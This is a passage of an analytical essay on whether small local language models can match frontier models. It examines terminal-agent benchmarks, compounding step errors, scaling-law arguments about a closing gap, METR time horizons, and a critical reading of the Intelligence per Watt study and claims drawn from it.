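Search helps least when the question doesn't name the thing to look up. *AgentIR* (2026) describes a search for a musician from a country that joined the European Union in 1995. The model recalled that this meant Sweden, Finland or Austria, and guessed that a musical style with a "euphoric finale" was progressive house. Both guesses were right and left far fewer artists to check. *SciExplore* (2026) likewise observed that research agents often guess the answer from memory and then search mainly to confirm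 it. A model that lacks the facts to make such guesses has to work through more possibilities. This may partly explain why the small Qwen model was so far behind on BrowseComp-Plus, although the larger model is also better at reasoning.

Search can make up for much of a small model's missing knowledge when a user asks about a named person, place or product. It helps much less when the model has to supply something the user didn't mention, such as a rare disease that fits a patient's symptoms.

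### Long jobs with tools

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) offers the most detailed comparison of small and large models on long jobs. The study tested models in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, on tasks including repairing software, processing data and setting up servers. The model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often many times over.

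The researchers compared two small models, each with 9 billion parameters, with GLM-5.2, the very large open-weight model. The small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. Each model made 32 separate attempts at the 100 tasks in OpenThoughts-TBLite and the 89 harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A program then checked whether each attempt had worked.

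| Test | Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 32 | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 61.8% | 38.2% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 succeeded 62.3% of the time on a single attempt. Tmax-9B needed all 32 attempts to solve about as many tasks.

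The table shows two kinds of failure: on tasks the model solves unreliably, and on tasks it never solved in 32 tries. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B failed 58% of the time, but it failed every try on only 15% of the tasks, so most of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes solve. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it failed every try on 39 of the 89 tasks, and trying to solve those with more attempts would take a lot of compute. Some of them may be just within reach, because a model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has about an even chance of failing 32 times in a row. With a success rate above 9%, such a run of failures would be unlikely.

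Further training mostly made the small model more reliable. On TBLite, Tmax-9B's single-attempt success rate was 13 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but the two models solved almost the same number of tasks at least once. On the harder test, training raised both the single-attempt success rate and the number of tasks solved at least once. This is encouraging for small models because Tmax-9B became more reliable without adding parameters.

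A model that sometimes succeeds is useful only if someone can tell which attempts worked. The researchers gave each model Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at every task and had it pick one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a random choice succeeded 21.6% of the time, and a perfect one would have succeeded 56.2% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 35.8% of the time and GLM-5.2's 44.0%. Even when choosing among 32 attempts, Qwen3.5-9B did far worse than GLM-5.2 did with a single attempt of its own. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one was.

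Small models also overestimated their chance of success. The researchers showed each model the task and had it estimate that chance before starting. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the average estimate was too high by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 24 for Tmax-9B and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen's estimates averaged about 63%, nearly three times its actual success rate. It estimated an 88% chance of success on one task that it failed 32 times and that GLM-5.2 solved 26 times. A plan in which a laptop handles easy jobs and passes hard ones to the cloud therefore can't rely on the small model to decide which are which.

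Large and small models failed in similar ways, by repeating steps, ignoring instructions or checking their work badly, but the small ones did so more often. Scores also depended on the software that connects a model to the terminal. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43% on TBLite with one such program and 25% with another, so a company could get much worse results than the study did.

Larger models that run on a single card would probably do better than these two, and Alibaba has since released a newer generation of Qwen. But GLM-5.2 wasn't at the frontier, so a comparison with the frontier would show a wider gap than the one Suvarna and colleagues studied. They report that the best system on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard scored 87.4%, while the strongest small models scored 28.8%.

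### How small errors add up

Long jobs magnify small differences in reliability. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ:

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Models that score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps look almost the same, but on jobs of 100 steps the first fails nearly two in three and the second one in ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest job that a model completes half the time as ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is its accuracy on each step. This is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes that job ten times as long.

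One test of how long models can carry out a simple task without error requires no outside knowledge. Models received a list of five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn they saw one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. When it answered without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

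The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout. In this experiment it rose, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Reasoning before each answer removed that effect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found another departure from the formula in two open reasoning models. Doubling the number of steps in a task made the models less accurate on the *same* first steps, largely because the longer task came with longer lists to read. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

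Real agents can also notice and correct mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave uncorrected errors, and the model completes 100 steps 90% of the time. If it corrects only half of its errors, it completes them 61% of the time. Checking work can therefore matter as much as doing it, and *Blind Spots* found small models weaker at both.

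Voting can replace some of this checking. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a job into tiny steps and collects answers to each step until one leads by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a million steps are feasible even when a single answer is wrong nearly one time in ten. This could suit a small model, because each vote takes little compute.

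Voting works only if the model gets each step right more often than it makes any particular mistake. In *LEAD* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini solved a puzzle about jumping checkers one move at a time, with 32 votes on each move. Its main difficulty was working out the new position after a move, and voting couldn't remove it. The answers also have to be comparable. A program can tell whether two moves on a board are identical, but two drafts of a contract clause will almost never match word for word, and deciding which is better takes judgement that small models lack.

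## Whether the gap to the moving frontier closes

The best models for a single graphics card probably trail the frontier by about a year. That lag could last indefinitely, or the gap in capability could close as both run out of room to improve. Researchers at MIT FutureTech concluded from a mathematical analysis in 2025 that cheap models eventually catch up. In a second analysis in 2026, some of them showed that whether they do depends on how one measures capability.

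### Why a growing budget can buy a shrinking lead

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two hypothetical developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training a model. One, whose models the paper calls "meek", never spends more. The other, the frontier developer, multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, in line with the growth of the largest training runs.

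Both developers gain from progress that anyone can use. Cheaper hardware gives them 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year on an unchanged budget. The frontier developer's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold.

A model's loss in predicting text falls as a power of the effective compute *C* used in training:

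Loss = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵅ

*E*, the error that no model can remove, is the same for both developers and drops out of the difference between their losses. After *t* years the gap is:

Gap = *A* / (*C*₀ × 3.92ᵗ)ᵅ − *A* / (*C*₀ × 14ᵗ)ᵅ

The researchers set *A* at 1,070 and *α* at 0.155. The starting compute *C*₀ is 10²⁰ operations, which is what $1,000 buys. With these values, the meek developer removes about 19% of its remaining avoidable loss each year and the frontier developer about 34%:

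| Years | Frontier budget | Avoidable loss, meek | Avoidable loss, frontier | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks for good. By then the frontier developer has removed most of the error it can, while the meek developer still has plenty left to remove. In year ten the frontier developer spends 336,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its lead is less than half what it was at the peak. In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray puts the peak at roughly five years, but the discrepancy matters little because the curve is fairly flat at the top.

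The exponent matters more. An earlier study of scaling found a value of 0.057, which delays the peak to nine or ten years.

A frontier model cost about $1,000 to train in 2017, so 2026 is roughly year nine. According to the formula, the frontier's lead over a $1,000 developer peaked around 2020 and has been shrinking since. That is hard to reconcile with experience, because a language model trained from scratch for $1,000 in 2026 would be far less capable than Claude Fable 5.2. Either a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in ability, or the formula leaves out much of what makes frontier models good.

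Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. At the usual 95% confidence, their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 30 in year ten. That is more than double, but 30 tokens is still only a sentence or two. The researchers doubt that their mathematical model applies when developers train on problems chosen for the language model or on text that a language model wrote. It assumes that both developers are learning to predict the same fixed body of human writing, which limits how much there is to learn.

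The researchers also apply the argument to people who only want to run a model. They consider a user who can always pay one cent per million tokens. Based on past price falls, they assume that the effective size of the model this buys grows ninefold a year. A model ten times as large normally takes about a hundred times the training compute, so this user catches up much faster than the meek developer. The gap disappears once the user can afford to run the largest model.

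The evidence on whether the gap closes is mixed. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro quickly approached the best score at any price. When the researchers grouped models by number of parameters instead, the gap appeared constant or growing, though they call the data inconclusive. The comparison by size is more relevant to laptops, where memory is the tighter limit. MMLU-Pro scores also can't exceed 100%, so cheap models were bound to narrow the gap once the leading models got near that limit.

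### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

The last column of the table suggests that whether the gap closes depends on how it is measured. The difference between the two losses shrinks after year three, but their ratio keeps growing, so the meek developer appears to be catching up on the first measure and falling further behind on the second.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) classifies measures of performance by whether the gap closes. All three researchers behind the 2025 study took part. The paper covers any measure that changes smoothly with training compute and never falls as compute rises. Such a measure is *meek* if the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, even though one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. Otherwise it is *mighty*, and some gap always remains, which may grow forever or settle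 at a fixed size.

In symbols, let *P*(*C*) be the performance that compute *C* produces. Let the slower developer's compute grow by a factor of *a* each year and the faster one's by *b*, with *b* > *a* > 1. The measure is meek if, for every such *a* and *b* and every starting point *C*₀:

*P*(*bᵗC*₀) − *P*(*aᵗC*₀) → 0 as *t* grows

The simplest theorem is that every measure with a ceiling is meek, meaning that the gap between a faster and a slower developer eventually closes. Both developers' compute keeps growing, so their scores rise towards the same ceiling. The faster developer gets close to it sooner and then has almost nothing left to gain, while the slower one keeps improving. This applies to any test marked out of 100, whatever its subject. When cheap models are reported to be catching up on such a test, the marking scheme may explain more of the change than the models do.

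A measure without a ceiling can be meek too, but only if it grows extraordinarily slowly. The dividing line is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Provided that its growth is reasonably regular, an unbounded measure is meek exactly when:

*P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0 as *C* grows

This line comes from taking logarithms of the two developers' compute twice. The first logarithm turns exponential growth into steady growth, at a rate of log *a* for one developer and log *b* for the other, so the ratio of the two logarithms settles at log *b* / log *a*. The second turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. With growth factors of 3.92 and 14, the ratio is 1.93 and the difference is 0.66. The slower developer would stay 0.66 units behind when measured by log log *C*. On any measure that grows more slowly than log log *C*, the gap disappears.

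Hardly any useful measure grows as slowly as log log *C*, which increases from 3.8 to only 4.5 when compute rises from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰. A measure that rises in proportion to log *C* grows much faster, and the gap to the frontier on that measure grows without limit. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from many tests is roughly of this kind. Epoch AI's index uses a similar method and has no top score. The average gap between open-weight and closed models on that index was slightly larger in May 2026 than in October 2025. Two readings can't establish a trend, and these are mostly big models with growing budgets, but there is no sign of the gap closing.

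### Success on a task and the length of a task

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI agents. The first has to check the agent's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible each time. Success can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second wants to hand over the longest job that the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Jobs have no maximum length, so this engineer can always get more done with the better model.

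Both engineers could be using the same measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The curve can also be used to find the success rate at a given task length.

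Fogelson and colleagues took an older METR trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, and started a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The fixed-budget developer then moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these results:

| Date | One-hour task: frontier | One-hour task: fixed budget | 50% horizon: frontier | 50% horizon: fixed budget |
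|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 75% | 42% | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |
| March 2029 | 98% | 80% | 123 hours | 5 hours |
| March 2032 | 99.9% | 96% | 4,300 hours | 35 hours |
| March 2035 | over 99.9% | 99% | 154,000 hours | 248 hours |

On the one-hour task, the gap falls from 32 percentage points to less than one. On a four-hour task, it widens from about 29 points in 2026 to 40 in 2029, then narrows. Measured in hours of work, the gap grows throughout.

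The researchers offer these curves as illustrations, and the real frontier is already ahead of them. The curves put the frontier horizon at about eight hours in November 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), that month. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), METR found that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

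If small models remain one year behind on this measure, they could handle tasks about a tenth as long as the frontier could, because task length doubles more than three times a year at that pace. That would mean 4-hour tasks against 40-hour tasks today, and 40 against 400 a year later. METR found in 2025 that DeepSeek's mid-year models were about as capable at autonomous work as the frontier models of late 2024. Those models were too large for a laptop, so assuming a one-year lag for small models is not obviously pessimistic.

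Task length is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold gap between a small model and a large one could therefore be minor or serious, depending on the task lengths involved. Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained software jobs that a program can mark. Faisal reports that the same models still do worse than people when the work calls for judgement.

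### Fewer errors, and chess

Measuring the gap by reliability also supports opposite answers about whether it closes. When errors are rare, a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its avoidable loss, so halving the errors means halving that loss. This takes 2 to the power 1/*α* times as much compute, or 87 times when *α* is 0.155, which Fogelson and colleagues round to 90. Cutting errors tenfold, for example from 1% to 0.1%, would take nearly three million times as much.

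At the growth rates in the 2025 study, a frontier developer halves its error rate about every 1.7 years and a meek one every 3.3 years. Both error rates approach zero, so the difference between them does too. But engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines (99.9% is three nines), and on that scale the frontier developer's lead keeps growing. That scale is more useful for long jobs, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin everything.

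The figure of 90 applies to learning from a fixed body of text. If that were the only source of improvement, the length of task a model can finish would double about every 20 months. METR has measured doubling times of seven months and, more recently, 3.6 months. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the correction of mistakes presumably explain much of the difference. Neither study can show whether a developer with a fixed budget can keep up with those improvements.

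Chess illustrates the end of this process. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program is of no extra use to someone who only wants to beat people. The extra strength still matters when programs play each other. A common rating method gives each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If the champion has a strength of 1, a phone 1,000 and a program on a large computer 100,000, the phone beats the champion in 99.9% of games and the large computer does so in 99.999%. The large computer beats the phone in 99% of games.

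Draws and the possibility of perfect play complicate this in real chess, but the phone can still be as good as the big machine for almost every human purpose, even though it loses nearly every game against it.

### What could delay convergence or prevent it

The theorems describe the very long run and don't show when the gap will become small. In the stylised example, a fixed-budget developer is still 18 points behind on a one-hour task in 2029, six years after starting level, and an investor could make or lose a lot of money in that time.

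They also hold only while the slower developer keeps improving. A frontier company may keep its discoveries secret, and if other developers benefited only from cheaper hardware, a meek developer would take about four times as long to reach any given level. Progress that helps large training runs more than small ones would also favour the frontier developer, but it wouldn't change which measures eventually converge.

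In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined how much secrets matter by comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to the compute used to train them. Progress shared by the whole field made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is somewhat faster than the rate assumed in the meek-models study.

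Companies' own techniques mattered more for smaller models. Small rivals would have needed 61 times as much compute to match some developers, although efficiency varied about 41-fold between models from the same company. So secrecy may matter less for keeping the lead at the frontier than for making the best small models. The data end in early 2025, before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, and the main results are based on the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

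Small models also differ from "meek" models, which are trained on a fixed budget. Alibaba and Google can spend more every year on training a model that fits on a laptop, and they can have it learn from a larger model. This is probably why single-card models lagged the frontier by about as much in 2026 as in 2025. On a fixed budget, they would have improved at 55% of the frontier's speed, and the lag would have grown by more than five months.

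A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, which limits the size of the model it can run. Developers keep getting more reasoning and coding ability out of each parameter, but not more recall of obscure facts. For recall at a fixed size, *a* is therefore about 1, and the theorem's condition *a* > 1 is not met. Unless laptops get more memory or the model looks the facts up, a laptop model could remain behind indefinitely on a test of rare facts, even though scores are capped at 100%.

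### Rewards that go to the best

Sometimes the size of the lead hardly matters. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a model that scores 99.2% wins the whole contract over one that scores 99.1%. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their theorems don't cover such rewards, because they depend on rivals' scores as well as the model's own. The frontier model could win every time, even as its lead on the test shrinks towards zero.

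Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expected this in trading, law and entertainment. A slightly faster trader can take a profit before anyone else, and a lawyer's argument has to beat the one on the other side. Chance makes a small lead less valuable. If evidence and judges decide most lawsuits, a slightly better model will win only slightly more than half of them, so clients would pay less for that lead than they would in a contest that the better model always wins.

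Leading companies can also keep their customers after losing their advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a company that builds its model into software people already use, which makes switching inconvenient. That could support revenue from work where every model is good enough, but the company would not need to run its largest model for that work.

### Where heavy spending buys a lasting lead

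The case for financing frontier models depends on which kind of performance customers pay for. Fogelson and colleagues argue that exponentially growing investment brings only a temporary advantage where performance has a ceiling, but a lasting one where it has none. Jayson Lynch, who worked on both studies, told Murray when discussing the earlier one, "You can think of scale as a short-term strategy." According to the later study, that is true only for work where performance has a ceiling.

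A good deal of office work looks bounded. Pilz and colleagues describe a voice-controlled app that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands, so better recognition of rare words adds nothing. Sorting invoices and transcribing meetings are similar. Once a small model does these tasks almost perfectly, customers have little reason to pay for a frontier model. Running a software project from start to finish looks unbounded, because a customer who can delegate a week of work will probably want to delegate a month of it.

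Even when a test has a maximum score, the results can be a poor guide to a model's value if jobs get bigger and failures become more expensive. A 1% failure rate costs an average of $1 per job when each failure costs $100, and $1,000 per job when each failure costs $100,000. A customer with expensive failures may therefore keep paying for an improvement from 99% to 99.9% success that another customer wouldn't notice. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about AI misbehaviour, which could become rarer while each instance does more harm.

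The frontier's lead also depends on customers, because developers' budgets can grow exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to pay for them. If most customers settle for bounded work, frontier developers will eventually have to slow their spending, and the gap in compute will grow more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures still converge, but later, if both developers' compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. On unbounded measures, a much sharper slowdown could shrink even a gap that would otherwise persist.

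## The share of today's requests that small models can answer

If much office work is bounded, small models can take it over once they are good enough for most of what people ask, even if frontier models stay ahead. This is the second claim in the case against the data centres. The usual evidence is the Stanford study *Intelligence per Watt*, in which Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that local models could answer 88.7% of about a million requests. That figure assumes that each request always goes to the right model out of more than 20. The best single model could answer 71.3%.

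### What the study tested

The researchers used one-message requests with no follow-up. They took half a million each from WildChat, a collection of messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and NaturalReasoning, a set of questions with reference answers in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. They added 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam in 285 disciplines. They compared the local models with three closed models that were current in October 2025.

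Answers on the two exams were marked against the correct option. For NaturalReasoning, a language model judged each answer against the reference answer. Chat messages have no single right answer, so the judge compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, and a win or a tie for the local model counted as a success.

The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered successfully:

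| Model | WildChat | NaturalReasoning | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5 | 77.9 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 76.9 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.2 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.3 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 51.8 |
| Best local model for each request | 97.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 77.0 |

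The headline figures appear to be unweighted averages of the four columns, so the two exams account for half of each figure even though they contain less than 4% of the requests. If every request counted equally, GPT-OSS-120B would score about 77%.

Large models fail many of these requests too. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 80.3% and GPT-5 78.9%, so the small models' 71.3% does not mean that the other 28.7% of requests need the cloud. A more useful measure for an investor is the share of a frontier model's successes that a small model can match. On NaturalReasoning, GPT-5 was right 82.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 65.0%. GPT-OSS-120B therefore correctly answered between 58% and 78% of the questions that GPT-5 got right, depending on how far their mistakes overlap.

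The chat scores are harder to interpret. They put GPT-OSS-120B seven points above GPT-5, a ranking few people who have used both would agree with. They also count ties as successes, which raises every model's score. If the judge called 40% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, a model as good as Qwen3-235B would score 70%. A high score therefore shows that a model's replies were seldom judged worse than Qwen3-235B's, but not that they were as good as the best closed model's. Saad-Falcon and colleagues name GPT-4o as the judge in their description of the method, but Qwen3-235B in their list of limitations. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it may have favoured its own replies.

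Models that fit easily on a laptop did noticeably worse. On the three tests with right answers, the researchers' scores put Qwen3-14B behind the best closed models by 10.3 points on SuperGPQA, 11.8 on MMLU-Pro and 22.9 on NaturalReasoning. The researchers state the range as 11.8 to 13.2 points, but the 13.2 looks like a mistake, because it matches the NaturalReasoning gap for Qwen3-32B, a model more than twice the size.

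### The rise from 23% to 71%

The best single local model succeeded on 23.2% of requests in 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B), 48.7% in 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71.3% in 2025 (GPT-OSS-120B). The models differ greatly in size. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total, Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion and GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion.

Part of the rise from 2024 to 2025 therefore comes from using a model 15 times as large. Qwen3-8B, the same size as the 2024 model, averaged about 58%, so better models of equal size account for roughly two fifths of that year's gain. The 2023 figure may also be too low, because the model name given, Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, refers to the version not trained as an assistant, which would be bad at answering messages.

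Still, excluding the 120-billion-parameter model, which needs a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, lowers the 2025 result by less than five points. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 66.7%, and it fits on a good laptop because it needs only about 10 gigabytes at four bits per parameter.

### What perfect selection adds

Saad-Falcon and colleagues got from 71.3% to 88.7% by giving every request to all the local models and counting a success if any of them succeeded. This method relies on knowing which answers are right, which a user doesn't know.

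When many models are tested, lucky guesses raise the score this method gives. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 88% of the questions. The effect is far smaller with real models, because they know a great deal and tend to make the same mistakes.

The local pool beat "cloud routing" on three of the four tests, but the cloud figures for those three are just the scores of the best single closed model. The researchers call the local pool's advantage a selection effect.

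The paper also gives two different results for NaturalReasoning. At least one local model answered 88.3% of the questions in the main comparison, but only 63.0% in the breakdown by occupation. GPT-OSS-20B alone answered 67.3%, and the share answered by at least one model can't be lower than the share answered by the best one, so the 63.0% must come from different models or different questions. Averaging it with the breakdown's 98.4% for chat gives a ceiling of 80.7% instead of 88.7%.

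The higher figure has spread without its conditions. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, continues the yearly series with 89% for 2026 and writes that another local AI selects the model for each task. The result uses the same 2025 models, and no AI selected among them. The description attached to his chart does label the 89% as a ceiling and a different measure.

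### Whose requests these were

Only the WildChat half of the study's data consists of messages that people typed to a chatbot, and 47% of those concerned arts, design, sport, entertainment or media. Business and finance made up 3.9%, office administration 1.4% and legal services 1.0%. The half a million NaturalReasoning questions included 25 about office administration. A company can therefore learn little from the study about how much of its own work a laptop could do.

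Small models seem to handle simple office requests well, though. At least one local model matched Qwen3-235B on 91.6% of chat messages about office administration and 97.8% of those about business and finance. On NaturalReasoning, success fell to 55.3% for business and finance and 40.8% for architecture and engineering.

Ordinary requests may also be easier than the study's half-and-half mixture. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which 77% of ChatGPT requests were for practical guidance, information or help with writing. If GPT-OSS-120B did as well on those requests as on WildChat, and as well on the other 23% as on NaturalReasoning, it would succeed on about 84% of all requests.

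The models are also now more than a year old. By April 2026, models that fit on one graphics card had roughly matched GPT-5 on combined tests, so today's small models could probably answer more of the same million requests. But people's requests have changed. The researchers left out conversations, images and anything over 32,000 characters, and their main results don't cover agents.

The researchers ran a small agent test, with 165 general-assistant tasks and 80 terminal tasks. An open-weight model called MiniMax-M2.5 completed 16.4% of the assistant tasks on a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors and 14.2% on a Mac. It completed 39.7% of the terminal tasks on the server and 37.5% on the Mac. The Mac ran a compressed version of the model, so the two-point difference mostly reflects the effect of compression. No closed frontier model took the test. The researchers call it a sanity check,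 which is fair, and investors can't use it to judge how far small models trail large ones as agents.

### Routing

A company that wants to use small models without accepting their failures can install a router, a program that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Some routers choose the model by comparing the request with earlier ones with known outcomes, and others use a small language model to choose.

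Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million requests. Four local models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, shared the work with Qwen3-235B in a data centre. The baseline sent every request to Qwen3-235B, and the savings were:

| Router | Energy | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

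Each imperfect router's savings are almost exactly the perfect router's savings multiplied by its accuracy. This follows from assuming that every misrouted request ends up with the large model, so mistakes waste money but never produce a bad answer.

Real routers also make a more harmful mistake, which is to send hard requests to the small model. Suppose that a small model can handle 81 of every 100 requests, and that the router classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It sends about 16 easy requests to the large model, which costs more than necessary, and about four hard requests to the small model, which gets them wrong. In the simulation those four reach the large model anyway, but in an office somebody has to notice the bad answer first. About one in 18 of the small model's answers would be bad. The researchers cite a range of 70% to 85% for real workloads, so an accuracy of 80% is realistic,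 but the promise of unchanged quality is unrealistic.

The savings are also little guide to where the models should run, because the researchers attribute most of them to the models' smaller size and not to any advantage of local hardware. A cloud company could put the same router in front of small models in its own data centre. The cost column uses the prices that cloud hosts charged for these models on OpenRouter in August 2025, with the smallest model priced at zero. The column is therefore closer to an estimate of what a customer could save by renting smaller models than of what they would save by running them on a laptop.

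### Klement's reading of the study

Klement urges investors to read the paper in full. Most of his numbers come from it, but he reads too much into some of them. Where his numbers differ slightly from the paper's, he was probably using an earlier version.

| Klement's claim for small models | Nearest figure in the study | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| As good or better on 98.6% of chats | 98.4% | At least one local model matched Qwen3-235B |
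| As good or better on 62.5% of reasoning tasks | 63.0% | At least one local model answered correctly |
| As good or better on 81.2% overall | 80.7% | The average of the chat and reasoning figures |
| Energy and computing costs 50–85% lower | 62–80% | Simulated savings from routing |
| An American market of about $10 trillion | $9.3 trillion | Industry output weighted by a large model's exam scores |
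| Seven times the work per watt | About 7 | One small model on a phone and on workstations |

His conclusion that small models can replace data centres in "four out of five use cases" rests on the 81.2% figure, which requires perfect selection. The judge checked the reasoning answers against references, so that part doesn't compare small models with large ones. One long agent job can also use as much computing as thousands of chats, so the share of requests that small models can answer doesn't show how much computing they could replace.

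Klement also reports that small models now solve 99% of the easiest reasoning tasks and 51.5% of the hardest. The researchers sorted the tasks by the smallest model that could solve them in August 2025, so small models were bound to score almost perfectly on the easiest levels that year. They defined the hardest level as tasks that no model in their comparison could solve. Their text gives a success rate of 4.7% on those tasks, but the chart caption gives 51%. The lower figure fits the definition much better. If it is correct, local models have barely improved on the hardest tasks since 2023, when they solved 3.3%.

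Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated the market figure by multiplying the output of each part of the American economy by a model's accuracy on exam questions about that kind of work. The $9.3 trillion figure is for Qwen3-235B, which the study treats as a cloud model. Other tests gave results from $6.8 trillion to $20.3 trillion. The researchers describe these figures as upper limits on the work AI could address, and none is an estimate of what anyone would pay for it.

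Klement's most serious misreading is to present the sevenfold efficiency figure as an advantage of small models on a desktop or phone over large ones in the cloud. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-4B, on an iPhone 16 Pro and on two workstation processors. The phone got about seven times as much accuracy per watt because it drew 9.5 watts, compared with 220 to 240 for the workstations. It also took 37 seconds per question, compared with about three for the workstations, and answered 38.0% correctly, compared with 44.5%. The comparison included no large model or data centre. On identical models, the study's data-centre processors were more efficient than the Mac.

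Klement's claim about the direction of change is better supported. Models that people can own can answer most ordinary chat requests, and the share they can answer is rising.

### A lower bar for agents

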